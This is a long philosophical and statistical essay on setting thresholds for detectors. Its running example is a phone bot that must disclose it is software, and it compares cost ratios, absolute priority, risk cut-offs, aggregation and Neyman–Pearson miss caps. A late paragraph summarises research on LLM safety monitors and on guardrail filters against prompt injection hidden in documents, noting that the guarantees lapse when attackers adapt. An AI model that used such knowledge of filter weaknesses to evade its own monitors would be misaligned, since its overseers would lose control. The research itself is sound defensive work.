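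Burger first considered who bears the risk of each error. In a dispute over money, the two sides share that risk about equally, which corresponds to k = 1. Wrongful confinement injures a person far more than a failure to confine them injures the state, so the state should bear more of the risk. But he thought a wrongful release was less tolerable than a wrongful acquittal, because someone with a severe untreated illness is "neither wholly at liberty nor free of stigma". He added that a wrongful commitment is easier to correct than a wrongful conviction, since doctors and relatives keep seeing the patient. These reasons all concern how bad one error is compared with the other, so they all belong in k.

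Burger had another reason, which the formula can't accommodate. He thought psychiatric diagnosis was so uncertain that the state might never be able to prove dangerousness beyond a reasonable doubt, and that many people in need of care would go without it. Under the cost-ratio rule, the fact that few cases reach a threshold is no reason to lower it. If k calls for 95% confidence and the evidence never supports more than 80%, the court should commit nobody. Burger considered the total number of misses as well as the balance in each case, which is what someone would do if they doubted that the exchange rate between misses and false alarms is constant.

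He also valued a standard of proof for its symbolic meaning, and conceded that no direct study had shown whether jurors can tell the three standards apart. *Clear but Unconvincing* disputes his choice, arguing that the Court should have required proof beyond a reasonable doubt because the lower standard violates patients' liberty and damages their health and public safety.

Neither judgment gives absolute priority to avoiding the graver error. Burger repeats an earlier ruling that the state need not take every conceivable step, "at whatever cost", to avoid convicting an innocent person. Dworkin likewise holds that the accused have no right to the most accurate trial possible. So people can treat an error as a serious injustice and still weigh it against other things.

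### The ratio of errors is not the exchange rate

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. This could mean that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, in which case k is one tenth and a court should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds about 91%. It could also mean that courts should aim for ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. Michael DeKay argued in 1996 that people often confuse these two readings. The relative badness of the errors determines the threshold, but the number of each error also depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well the evidence separates them from the innocent.

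An auditor could make the same mistake with the phone bot by taking the ratio of false alarms to misses as the value the company places on a miss. At B there are 2,970 false alarms and 10 misses a day, or 297 false alarms per miss, yet B is the best choice if the company values one deception at any number of awkward disclosures between 62 and 1,870. The ratio happens to lie in that range, but it doesn't have to.

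A policy's ratio of false alarms to misses does not necessarily reveal the cost ratio used to set its threshold. In a cancer example, Bakalar and colleagues suppose that a missed cancer is four times as bad as unnecessary chemotherapy, which gives a threshold of 20% for everyone. Among their invented patients, this policy produces 11 unnecessary treatments and 2 missed cancers in women, a ratio of 5.5, and 6 unnecessary treatments and 3 missed cancers in men, a ratio of 2. The doctors used the same cost ratio for both sexes, and the results differ only because women's and men's risks are distributed differently. Someone who mistook the results for cost ratios would accuse the doctors of caring almost three times as much about missed cancers in women.

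Error rates can mislead in the same way. Long imagines the organiser of a caving trip who has to exclude people over six feet tall and can judge height only from the length of a person's stride. A given stride is equally good evidence of height in men and women, and the organiser applies one cut-off to everybody. Among people who would have fitted, this wrongly excludes 20% of the women and 50% of the men, simply because more men are tall. Long concludes that a procedure's threshold determines how much weight people's interests get, and that its error rates don't measure that weight.

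### Whether a threshold names a price

A company that refuses to say how many awkward disclosures are as bad as one deception still has to run its bot at some threshold. Defenders of the cost-ratio rule say that the refusal only hides the ratio implied by that threshold, which may be one that nobody would defend. Stating the ratio at least lets other people object to it. Flores and colleagues give an example of a hidden ratio from prostate cancer, where a missed case may kill the patient and unnecessary treatment may leave him with erectile dysfunction. By their way of counting, a researcher who picks the most accurate detector treats erectile dysfunction as half as bad as death.

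Using different implied rates in different channels is also wasteful. The company imagined earlier accepts 62 awkward disclosures on the phone to prevent one deception, but refuses to accept 20 in its text chat. Suppose it could loosen the phone threshold enough to let through one more deception, which would avoid about 62 awkward disclosures, and tighten the chat threshold enough to prevent three deceptions, which would add about 60. There would then be two fewer deceptions and slightly fewer awkward disclosures. Even someone who denies that the two errors have any exchange rate has a reason to want this, unless they object to moving a deception from a chat user to a caller. A company can rule out such improvements only by applying the same implied rate everywhere.

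The usual reply is that an implied trade-off need not express a judgment of equal worth. Bakalar and colleagues calculate implied rates by assuming that the decision-maker minimises some total cost, which not every decision-maker does. The phone company may have chosen B because its managers decided that at most 1% of sincere questions should go unanswered. If background noise later made that limit harder to meet, they would have to accept more false alarms for each deception prevented, and the implied rate would rise even though nobody had changed their mind about deception. Bakalar and colleagues also allow the weights in a system to reflect its purpose instead of the objective size of each harm. For example, an umbrella maker may reasonably give keeping people dry priority over preventing cancer, even though cancer is a far greater harm than getting wet.

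The reply is right that if the managers had thought B and C incomparable and chosen B for some other reason, their choice wouldn't show that they believed a deception is worth fewer than 1,870 awkward disclosures. But the reply doesn't answer the argument from waste, which never relied on what the managers believe. The managers must still explain to the nine extra callers deceived each day why the company didn't choose C.

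## Giving the norm priority over any number of nuisances

A company that refuses to set an exchange rate between deceptions and awkward disclosures can still follow a definite rule. Under absolute priority, it chooses the setting that leaves the fewest people deceived and considers awkward disclosures only to break ties. For the phone bot, that setting is D, where the bot discloses at every turn.

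Many moral theories contain a principle of this form. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) cites Kant, who thought that people must keep their promises whatever the consequences, and Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime they did not commit. Such principles are easiest to apply when people know whether an act would violate them. A detector supplies only a probability that a caller's question is sincere, so anyone who gives honesty absolute priority must also say what honesty requires when deception is only possible.

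### Infinite badness and ranked dimensions

Decision theorists give each possible outcome a number for how good or bad it is, multiply it by the outcome's probability and add up the results. If every awkward disclosure adds the same amount of badness, one deception can outweigh any number of them only if it is infinitely bad.

*How to Model Lexical Priority* (Martin Smith, 2025) shows why infinity is a poor choice. A patient will die without treatment, and a doctor can give any of three medicines that all cure the disease but cause a fatal reaction with probability 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001 respectively. The doctor should clearly give the last one. But infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so the three medicines come out equally bad and the theory permits any of them. A, B and C are likewise all infinitely bad, although A leaves fifty times as many callers deceived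 as C. If a technical fault ruled out D, this model would give the company no reason to prefer C to A.

A better model gives each outcome a separate number for each kind of value and ranks the kinds. Smith writes a death as (−1, 0) and a headache as (0, −1). We compare options by their first numbers, and use the second only if the first are equal. The medicines now score (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), against (−1, 0) for no treatment, and the doctor must give the third. The phone bot's expected daily totals are (−50, −495) at A, (−10, −2,970) at B, (−1, −19,800) at C and (0, −99,000) at D. The model ranks D first, then C, B and A, so it still identifies the best remaining option when D is unavailable.

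Smith also offers an interpretation that doesn't require infinite differences in value. He suggests that headaches matter morally only once people have taken appropriate precautions against loss of life. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach offers a related justification and traces it to Kant's view that a good will is the condition of every other good. On this view, the good that an act does may lose some or all of its value if the act wrongs somebody. The convenience of the phone company's callers would then count for little or nothing if the company could provide it only by leaving other callers deceived.

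The ranked model is still very strict, however. Suppose an adjustment to C would lower the expected number of misses from 1 a day to 0.999 and add 50,000 awkward disclosures. The adjusted version would rank higher, because the model counts awkward disclosures only when the expected numbers of misses are exactly equal, and expected values hardly ever are.

### Tiny risks and cut-offs

Even D is not perfectly safe. A crackle on the line could drown out a disclosure, so repeating it three times in each turn would be safer, and closing the phone line would be safer still. If closing the line were a fifth option, it would rank above D under absolute priority.

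Huemer raises this problem for every theory that forbids any risk of a violation. Almost anything a person does might break some promise they have forgotten. A court that could punish only when it was certain of guilt could never punish anyone. If a theory instead forbids only acts that are certain to be violations, it forbids practically nothing. The company could then operate at A, or with no trigger at all, because it is never certain that a particular caller is asking sincerely.

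The obvious compromise is to forbid an act only if the probability of a violation exceeds a fixed cut-off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes two objections from Frank Jackson and Michael Smith. One is that any particular cut-off seems arbitrary, since nobody can say why 0.1% is acceptable and 0.2% is not.

Their other objection, from 2006, concerns risks that add up. Two skiers are heading down separate slopes, and each is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can stop each skier only by shooting him. Suppose that killing a deliberate attacker to save others is permissible, but killing someone who has no idea of the danger is absolutely forbidden. Suppose also that the theory forbids killing when the chance of innocence is above 10%, and that each skier has an independent 8% chance of being innocent. The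 marksman may then shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so he may not shoot both. The theory could avoid this by judging each shot separately, but it would still seem to forbid killing both skiers with one bullet, and the number of bullets can hardly matter.

With only two skiers, someone might accept that the second shot becomes wrong after the first. Huemer thinks this answer loses its appeal when a policy covers very many acts. He imagines courts that convict only when the probability of innocence is below a thousandth of the cut-off, or below 1 in 10,000 if the cut-off is 10%. If every conviction carried nearly that much risk, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person would pass 10% after little more than a thousand convictions, and a large country holds millions of trials.

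The phone bot at B has the same risk per act, because it misses in 1 turn in 10,000. With 100,000 turns spread evenly over a day, the chance of at least one miss passes 10% in about 15 minutes and is above 99.99% for the whole day. Even at C, where misses are ten times rarer, the chance is about 63% for a day and 99.9% for a week.

A company could try to stay below the cut-off by treating it as a budget and tightening the threshold as the day went on. Callers in the evening would then hear far more awkward disclosures than callers in the morning, for reasons unrelated to their own calls. Huemer draws similar consequences for juries. If jurors must count only the risks they have taken themselves, a juror who has served before needs stronger evidence than a newcomer on the same jury. If they must count everybody's risks, the standard of proof rises towards certainty with each trial in the country.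 If each company had its own budget, a firm could also get ten budgets by splitting into ten subsidiaries.

Lee-Stronach proves that the problem affects every theory that decides whether to forbid an act by its risk alone, without considering the alternatives. If such a theory permits some risky acts and absolutely forbids others, it will sometimes treat morally equivalent acts differently, as it does with the skiers. It can also fail to choose the lesser wrong. If the only available settings were A and B and both exceeded the cut-off, the theory would forbid both, although A leaves five times as many people deceived. The ranked model avoids both problems by comparing the options, but it forbids nearly all avoidable risk.

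### Ignoring very small risks

One repair is to keep the ranked dimensions but let people ignore sufficiently small risks. Smith credits Lee-Stronach with the idea and illustrates it with a short drive to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend. The drive has a 0.00000001 probability of killing someone, which is enough to forbid it under the ranked model. If the driver may ignore any risk below 0.00000002, they can leave the possible death out of the decision and make the trip to relieve the friend's headache. Smith treats ignoring the risk as permitted, not required, so staying at home isn't wrong either.

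Suppose the phone company may ignore the possibility that a question is sincere whenever its probability is below some value t. The bot then discloses when the probability is above t, as it would under the cost-ratio rule if one deception were as bad as about 1/t awkward disclosures. A cut-off of 1% leads to B and a cut-off of 0.01% leads to C. The company has avoided naming an exchange rate, but it must still choose a number that has the same effect. It would choose the two numbers for different reasons. If disclosures became twice as annoying, the bot would make fewer of them under the cost-ratio rule, but a cut-off on ignorable risks need not change. This difference is smaller on Lee-Stronach's account, which lets the cut-off depend on the moral stakes and on pressure of time and resources.

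How someone divides up the possible outcomes also affects which ones they may ignore. Smith imagines a pile of ten million identical pills, a few of them deadly and the rest painkillers. Suppose a person may ignore any outcome with a probability below one in five million. If one pill is deadly, the chance of picking it is one in ten million, so they may give a pill to a friend with a headache. If ten are deadly, the chance of picking a deadly pill is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of picking any particular deadly pill is still one in ten million, so someone who lists the ten as separate outcomes may ignore all of them. The problem is worse if they also list each harmless pill separately, because all ten million outcomes then fall below the cut-off and none are left to include in the calculation.

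Lee-Stronach responds by comparing each outcome's probability with that of the most likely outcome, which guarantees that at least one outcome remains. Smith replies that further subdivision can still change the verdict. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) also lists this sensitivity to how people divide outcomes as a problem with ignoring improbable outcomes. A phone company could easily exploit it. At B, "a miss on this turn" has a probability of 1 in 10,000, but "a miss today" is practically certain. Managers who wanted to stay at B could get an even smaller probability by considering only misses of one phrasing, in one accent, before noon.

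Smith's own solution is to measure the risk of an outcome by how abnormal it would be, meaning how much explanation it would need if it happened. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver and a sound car needs an explanation, like a brake failure or someone running into the road. Picking a deadly pill at random needs none, even if only one pill in a billion is deadly, because each pill was equally likely to be picked. People may therefore ignore the risk of the crash, but never the risk of the pill. Subdivision no longer changes this verdict, because picking one particular deadly pill needs no more explanation than picking any of them.

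A detector with a known miss rate is much more like the pile of pills than the drive. The company expects about ten misses a day at B and one at C, even without a malfunction like a brake failure. It must not ignore these misses, so absolute priority leads back to D.

Repetition causes a different problem for failures that really are abnormal. In Smith's system, "at least one of these events happens" is exactly as abnormal as the least abnormal event on the list. A billion drives to the pharmacy would almost certainly kill someone, since the expected number of deaths is ten. Yet a death on at least one of them is no less abnormal than a death on one particular drive, so a planner who may ignore the risk of one drive may ignore the deaths from a billion. Smith acknowledges that his system can treat a highly probable outcome as ignorable and finds this troubling. He says a stricter cut-off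 where the stakes are high would help, but he leaves a full treatment for later work. For a policy that applies millions of times, probable but abnormal failures are among the most important ones to plan for.

### Judging each choice or each person separately

Perhaps the mistake is to add up the risks at all. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney develops this reply from a principle that people with very different moral views can accept, which is that we should not choose a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of goodness, it is at least as likely to turn out that good or better, and for some level it is more likely. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates a ticket that pays $1 if it lands heads, because both are equally likely to pay at least $1 but only the first can pay $2. Choosing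 a dominated option seems plainly irrational, and the principle doesn't require us to say how much better $2 is than $1, or how much a duty weighs against a pleasure.

Tarsney applies stochastic dominance to someone who may have promised to help a friend paint her house and would rather watch a match. On one turn of a phone call, the corresponding outcomes, from best to worst, are an honest answer to a sincere question, an ordinary reply to an ordinary question, an awkward disclosure and a deception. Suppose the question is sincere with probability p. Disclosing gives the best outcome with probability p and an awkward disclosure otherwise. Carrying on as normal gives an ordinary reply with probability 1 − p and a deception otherwise. Disclosing is always likelier to achieve the best outcome and to avoid the worst. It is at least as likely to achieve one of the two best outcomes only if p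 is at least 1 − p, so disclosure dominates when p is one half or more.

The resulting threshold of one half is the same as for equally bad errors, which is surprisingly lax for a theory that gives honesty absolute priority. By moving from A to B, the company already makes the bot disclose on turns where the probability is about 1.6%. Tarsney accepts that the result is only a minimum. A judge should not feel free to punish a defendant merely because the chance of innocence is 49% rather than 51%. Uncertainty about the lesser considerations can also lower the threshold. In one version of his example, the fan has a one in three chance of seeing their team lose, so the promise must prevail at a probability of 0.4.

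Tarsney proposes that duties apply to one choice at a time, so that the risks don't add up. On this view, shooting two skiers is permissible if each shot is permissible, whatever the total risk. He says this holds even if one bullet kills both, provided the marksman could have shot them separately, because the marksman then made two choices and carried them out with one movement.

Tarsney then challenges his own view with a series of cases. Someone may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. A thousand people may each do so, and so may one person a thousand times over, although the chance that an innocent person dies is then about 0.99996. It shouldn't matter if that person makes all thousand choices at once by pressing a master button. But suppose there is only the master button, so that the person must take all the risks or none. Tarsney thinks this last case is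 the least implausible place for a defender of absolute prohibitions to object, though he admits that treating it differently from the one before is very counterintuitive.

Setting a trigger threshold is like pressing a master button, because the one number a company picks determines what the bot does on every turn until someone changes it. Even if a human operator could justify each doubtful call on its own, Tarsney's defence would not apply to the manager who sets the threshold, because the manager makes a single choice knowing that it will leave people deceived. Tenenbaum's distinction between adopting a policy and making each decision under it supports the same conclusion.

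Another reply still adds up risks, but separately for each person. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (2008), argue that prohibitions of this kind protect individuals, so the cut-off should limit each individual's risk. The marksman may then shoot both skiers with any number of bullets, because neither has more than an 8% chance of being wronged. A limit on each person's risk suits a large policy much better than a limit on the total. If the average call to the phone bot lasts ten turns, there are 10,000 calls a day, and at B each carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a deception, however many other people call.

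The risks still add up for people who ring often. With a cut-off of 10%, a caller at B would exceed it on the 106th call. In Huemer's more damaging objection, a soldier in a just war can end it in any of three ways, each of which would save many more lives than it took. He can shoot one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can bomb a building that holds 500 people, with a 10% chance that all of them are innocent. Or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. A rule that nobody may face more than a 10% risk forbids only the first. Likewise, a limit on each caller's risk permits any number of deceptions as long as the company spreads them over enough people.

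Aboodi and colleagues also distinguish intended violations from foreseen ones. A system of criminal punishment will foreseeably punish some innocent people, but on their view it does not intentionally violate anyone's rights if the evidence passes the cut-off in every case. The phone company could likewise say that it foresees ten deceptions a day and intends none. But it could say the same of the fifty at A, so the distinction doesn't help it choose a row. The distinction is less useful when a false alarm is the more serious error, because a crisis service that sends the police to someone's home acts on that person deliberately. Huemer also points out that a ban on intentionally harming the innocent leaves open how probable someone's innocence must be for the ban to apply.

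### Letting nuisances count for less and less

A further proposal gives each additional nuisance less weight than the one before, so that no number of them together counts as much as one violation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives can be worth at most 100 in total, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. No number of rescues then justifies a certain killing, but enough of them can justify a risk of up to 10%. This approach takes tiny risks into account without letting them forbid everything.

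Smith objects that giving each additional headache less weight values people's well-being unequally. If the first headache counts as 1, the second as a half and the third as a quarter, the third sufferer matters less only because two others were already in pain. Lee-Stronach recognizes this problem and replies that a benefit can lose some of its moral value when achieving it requires a wrong.

The size of the bundle also causes problems for a trigger. Suppose a deception counts as 1,000, the day's first awkward disclosure counts as about 1, and later ones count gradually less, so that a day's total can approach 900 but never reach it. C's one expected deception then outweighs all the awkwardness at D, and the company should choose D. But a company with a hundredth of the calls would expect only 0.01 deceptions a day at C and 0.1 at B, and it should choose B if the weights decrease smoothly.

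The large company would also choose B if it added up the badness every 15 minutes instead of every day, and nothing about honesty determines which period it should use.

### Small burdens and similar claims

Some philosophers doubt that absolute priority is worth defending. Judith Jarvis Thomson calls it obviously true that no number of mild headaches outweighs a life, but Alastair Norcross has argued that enough headaches can. Most people would drive to the pharmacy to cure a headache, which makes his view attractive. If each drive carries a one in a hundred million risk of death, a hundred million drives would cure a hundred million headaches and cause one expected death. Anyone who approves of every drive seems to approve of the total. A defender of priority can answer that approving of each drive doesn't commit anyone to killing a person to cure the headaches. That answer is less useful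 to a planner who sets one rule for all the drives, since the planner chooses their combined outcome.

A middle view lets small burdens add up, but only against claims of roughly similar weight. *On Limited Aggregation* sets out Alex Voorhoeve's version, which he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims.

*On Limited Aggregation* explains that, on his rule, everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. It is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

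Moving from B to C spares nine callers a deception and adds 16,830 awkward disclosures. If one or two awkward moments are too slight to compete with a deception, the nine callers take priority. This rule depends on how much each person bears, so it supports moving on to D to spare the last deceived caller only if the disclosures are still a slight burden on each of the others. At D a caller hears about ten disclosures in a ten-turn call, and someone who rings every week would hear more than 500 a year. If that burden is serious enough to compete with a deception, the number of people who bear it matters too, and the company might stop at C, which absolute priority would not allow.

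Voorhoeve's measure of a claim's strength fits deception badly because it is based only on well-being. A caller who got good advice and never learned that the voice was synthetic may have lost no well-being, and if so would have a weaker claim than somebody who was briefly annoyed. To use the rule for norm violations, the company has to count the wrong itself toward the strength of a claim.

The rule gives more distinctive advice when both errors are serious. A needless police visit might be grave enough to compete with a missed suicidal crisis, in which case the number of visits needed to prevent each death matters. Horton (2021), in *Partial aggregation in ethics*, reports that complications arise when views of this kind are used to rank alternatives. One difficulty is that relevance is not transitive. Awkward conversations might compete with police visits, and police visits with deaths,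 even though awkward conversations never compete with deaths.

### What one caller can expect

The middle view, as applied so far, compares people after the errors have happened, when some callers have been deceived and others only bothered. Johann Frick and others instead ask whether a policy is acceptable to each person in advance, given the chances it offers them. The table applies this test to the phone bot, assuming ten-turn calls and a person who calls once a month for ten years.

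| Operating point | Chance of a deception per call | Awkward disclosures per call | Chance of at least one deception in ten years | Awkward disclosures in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 200 | 0.05 | 45% | 6 |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 | 11% | 36 |
| C | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 1.2% | 238 |
| D | 0 | 9.9 | 0 | 1,188 |

Moving from B to C would give this caller about 200 more awkward disclosures and reduce their chance of ever being deceived from 11% to 1.2%. Many people would probably decline, just as they accept a slightly higher risk of a fatal accident when they cycle to the shop instead of walking. The ratio is still 1,870 awkward disclosures for each deception prevented, but both burdens now fall on the same person. The caller can judge that trade-off without weighing their own comfort against someone else being deceived.

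The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma for theories that ask what people could reasonably reject, over whether to judge prospects in advance or results afterwards. If small risks are acceptable to everyone beforehand, a policy that imposes them seems fair. But across a large population a few people will almost certainly suffer the serious harm while many get a small benefit, and these theories usually deny that many small benefits can outweigh one serious complaint. At B the company can tell every caller that the risk was reasonable, but it must also tell ten callers a day that it left them deceived so that others would have smoother conversations.

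Judging prospects in advance is most convincing when callers have similar prospects, and they may not. People who never wonder whether the voice is human gain nothing from C but still hear all the extra disclosures. People whom the detector understands badly can object that they hear too few. The detector described earlier misses 10.5% of sincere questions from callers with a strong regional accent and 0.5% of those from everyone else. If both groups ask equally often, a monthly caller with the accent has about a 72% chance of at least one deception in ten years at B, compared with about 6% for other callers. That is worse than the average caller's 45% at A, so to defend B to callers with the accent, the company would have to show them figures for their own group instead of those in the table.

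## Capping misses and minimising false alarms

The phone company can instead cap misses. It decides on the highest miss rate it will accept, then chooses the setting within that limit with the fewest false alarms. This way it avoids disclosing at every turn, as it did under absolute priority, and doesn't have to say how many awkward disclosures are as bad as one deception, as a cost ratio requires. With a 2% cap, the company chooses B, because A misses 5% of sincere questions and C and D raise more false alarms than B. With a 0.5% cap, it chooses C.

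This approach suits errors whose harm is hard to put into numbers. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) gives the example of disease screening, where the anxiety and pain that errors cause "resist precise cost quantification". But the company still has to justify the cap on misses.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had similar doubts about putting numbers on such decisions. In *On the Use and Interpretation of Certain Test Criteria* (1928), they wrote that an investigator's reasons for accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "can very rarely be expressed in numerical terms". In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), they fixed a limit on how often a test may reject a true hypothesis, and looked for the test within that limit that most often rejects a false one.

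If rejecting a hypothesis corresponds to the trigger firing, they capped false alarms and minimised misses. The phone company reverses the roles, which makes no difference to the mathematics. Their result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common some evidence is in one class of cases than in the other. Suppose that the words "real person" occur in 20% of sincere questions and 0.1% of other turns. Their likelihood ratio is then 200. With the roles reversed, the way to get the fewest false alarms for a given miss rate is to fire whenever

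P(evidence | sincere question) / P(evidence | any other turn) ≥ c,

where the constant c is set so that the miss rate just meets the cap.

Any other rule that catches as many sincere questions raises more false alarms. It must skip some turns whose ratio is above c and make up for them by flagging turns whose ratio is below c, which include more ordinary speech for each sincere question.

At a fixed base rate, a higher likelihood ratio also means a higher probability that the question is sincere, so the cap and the cost ratio both give a threshold on the same scale. They differ only in how the company finds it. The lemma doesn't help anyone choose the cap. Neyman and Pearson recall Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a conviction should need, and answer that the number depends on matters such as whether the punishment is death or a fine. They say that striking the balance "must be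 left to the investigator".

### Caps in machine learning and safety filters

Neyman–Pearson classification applies the idea to detectors that learn from examples. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, showed that a threshold chosen to meet the cap on a labelled sample often exceeds it on new cases. They simulated 1,000 data sets and tuned a threshold on each to keep one error rate at or below 5%. Only about half of the thresholds had a true error rate below 5%, because the others had met the cap on the sample by luck. To fix this, they set aside labelled cases from the class that needs protection, rank them by score and choose a threshold strict enough that the chance of exceeding the cap is small.

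*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) offers a weaker guarantee that holds on average over the samples a designer might have drawn. The designer adds a small correction for sample size to the observed miss rate and picks a threshold that keeps the total under the cap. In a test on tumour images, the share of tumour pixels missed averaged 9.9% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. A company that calibrates only once could therefore do noticeably worse than the average.

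Researchers have recently applied both methods to safety filters. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) calibrate a threshold for stopping a language model's output and can cap either error. They know of no earlier monitor for language models that guarantees a miss rate. When they set a low cap on missed errors in mathematical solutions, false alarms were correspondingly high. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) follows Neyman and Pearson's original arrangement by limiting unnecessary interventions.

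Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, cap the share of attacks that a filter misses. Their filter is a general-purpose language model that outputs only "block" or "allow". Because there is no score to put a threshold on, they search for suitable written instructions instead. On a test of malicious commands hidden in documents, loosening the cap from 10% to 30% raised the share of harmless material that one filter let through from 58% to 86%. Every filter they certified stayed within its cap on fresh prompt-injection data, but the guarantee no longer holds if the mix of attacks changes or attackers adapt to the filter.

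### Mixing two thresholds at random

B misses only 1% of sincere questions, so under a 2% cap the company could reduce false alarms by choosing between A and B at random on each turn, with a 3/4 chance of B. It would then expect 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 50 = 20 misses a day, or 2%, and about 2,351 false alarms, 619 fewer than with B alone. To meet a 0.5% cap, it could choose C with a 5/9 chance and B otherwise, and expect 12,320 false alarms a day instead of the 19,800 with C alone.

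The draw between A and B affects only 40 of the 1,000 sincere questions a day. These 40 score between the two thresholds, and the draw results in ten of the callers who ask them being deceived. Another 950 questions score above both thresholds and always get an honest answer, while the other ten score below both and never get one.

The best case for using a lottery to decide who gets the weaker protection draws on the philosopher John Broome, whose view *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) applies to software. If two patients have equally strong claims to one kidney, giving it to either outright overrides the other's claim, whereas a lottery at least gives both a chance. But honest answers aren't scarce in the way kidneys are. The company could run B and answer all 40 callers honestly, so it would be holding the lottery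 only to spare other callers 619 awkward moments. Broome also distinguishes claims from rights, which can't be satisfied by offering a chance. If callers have a right to an honest answer, a three-in-four chance of one is therefore not enough.

Randomness also has practical drawbacks. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) objects that the same person may get different treatment on different occasions. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) describes a hypothetical borderline loan applicant who asks the bank to rerun its model until it approves the loan. Asking again is less of a problem with the phone bot, because it gives a deceived caller another chance to hear the truth.

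A finer threshold between A and B would usually be better than a lottery. If questions with higher scores are more likely to be sincere, the finer threshold would raise no more false alarms than the lottery, and it would miss only the questions that looked least sincere. The case for a lottery is strongest when the detector gives all 40 questions the same score and there is a real limit on responses, such as human reviewers having time for only 30 cases.

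### What could justify the number

Published caps tend to be round numbers. Tong and colleagues' algorithm defaults to 5%, and *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes the same figure as a long-standing convention in hypothesis testing. A cap on how often callers are deceived needs a better justification than convention.

A legal limit on misses gives the company a firm reason not to exceed it. But a statute that only requires bots to disclose when asked contains no miss rate, and a company that reads a 1% allowance into it is guessing how a regulator will treat honest failures. Even an explicit legal figure could be too lax, or as poorly explained as the 1.7% in the breast cancer guideline.

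Comparing software with people in the same role is most useful when it replaces them. Suppose trained counsellors overlook 8% of veiled messages about suicide. A detector that overlooks 5% leaves users better protected than before, but 8% is not therefore an acceptable rate, since the counsellors may be overworked. The counsellors' misses are also likely to be scattered, while a detector that cannot handle one phrasing may miss it every time. The comparison fails altogether for telling users that they are talking to software, because a human receptionist who mishears "Are you a real person?" leaves nobody with a false belief about the answer.

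A company also can't defend its cap on misses just by showing that its detector can't do better. A trigger that always fires misses nothing, so "the best rate the detector can reach" already assumes some limit on false alarms, and it also depends on the detector's design. *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) studied software that screens synthetic DNA orders for dangerous toxins. With a 5% cap on misses and only a measure of similarity to known toxins, the software flagged every harmless order when the toxin came from an unfamiliar family. Adding a panel of language models and a comparison of written descriptions eliminated misses in all ten families tested and false flags in nine. The best reachable rate is therefore better evidence against a lax cap than for a strict one. A company that could easily reach 0.5% has to explain why it set its cap at 2%.

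The people who would be wronged can judge the cap more directly. Under the exact 2% mixture, the monthly caller considered earlier has about a 21% chance of being deceived at least once in ten years and would hear 28 awkward disclosures. Under the exact 0.5% mixture, the chance falls to 6%, but the caller would hear 148 disclosures. If well-informed callers would accept the first combination, the company can defend its cap to them in terms of what they would experience. But their acceptance doesn't bind a caller who would have refused, and the cap must hold for callers with a strong regional accent as well as on average. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) similarly certifies error limits for software that checks surgical videos, both overall and for disputed cases, particular countries and particular equipment makers.

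Comparing failure rates across similar practices can reveal the inconsistent protection that Dworkin objects to. But people may tolerate a failure rate elsewhere only because nobody has measured it, and the same rate can reflect different amounts of effort. A 2% miss rate is lax if preventing one more deception takes five awkward disclosures, but much less lax if it takes 2,000.

For the phone bot, what callers could accept should matter most, because they bear both errors and the other comparisons don't take their views into account. What people could accept is a weaker basis for crisis detection, where the person an alert might save and the person it wrongs may view the risk very differently.

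### The exchange rate at the margin

Tightening a cap on misses enough to prevent one more miss adds some number of false alarms. Mathematicians call this number the cap's Lagrange multiplier.

| Cap on misses | Mixture that meets it exactly | False alarms per day | Awkward disclosures per further deception prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | B three times in four, otherwise A | 2,351 | 62 |
| 0.5% | C five times in nine, otherwise B | 12,320 | 1,870 |
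| 0.05% | D half the time, otherwise C | 59,400 | 79,200 |

The company therefore seems to end up with the single scale it hoped to avoid. Tian and Feng (2021) show in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* that, under suitable conditions, a problem with caps has the same solution as a problem with costs, in which the multiplier helps to set the cost of the capped error. They use this result to compute detectors that satisfy several caps at once. Neyman and Pearson's proof already contained such a multiplier, a constant "afterwards to be determined" by the limit.

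The earlier reply about implied rates applies here too, since the company chose the miss rate and the 62 in the table follows from it. The reply works if callers accepted a 2% miss rate or a law set one. It fails if managers looked at the false alarms at each possible cap and stopped where a stricter cap seemed to add too many, because they then decided how many false alarms it was worth accepting to prevent a miss and wrote that decision down as a miss rate. Tong and colleagues offer a graph of both error rates for choosing the cap, which makes it easy to choose the cap by this trade-off.

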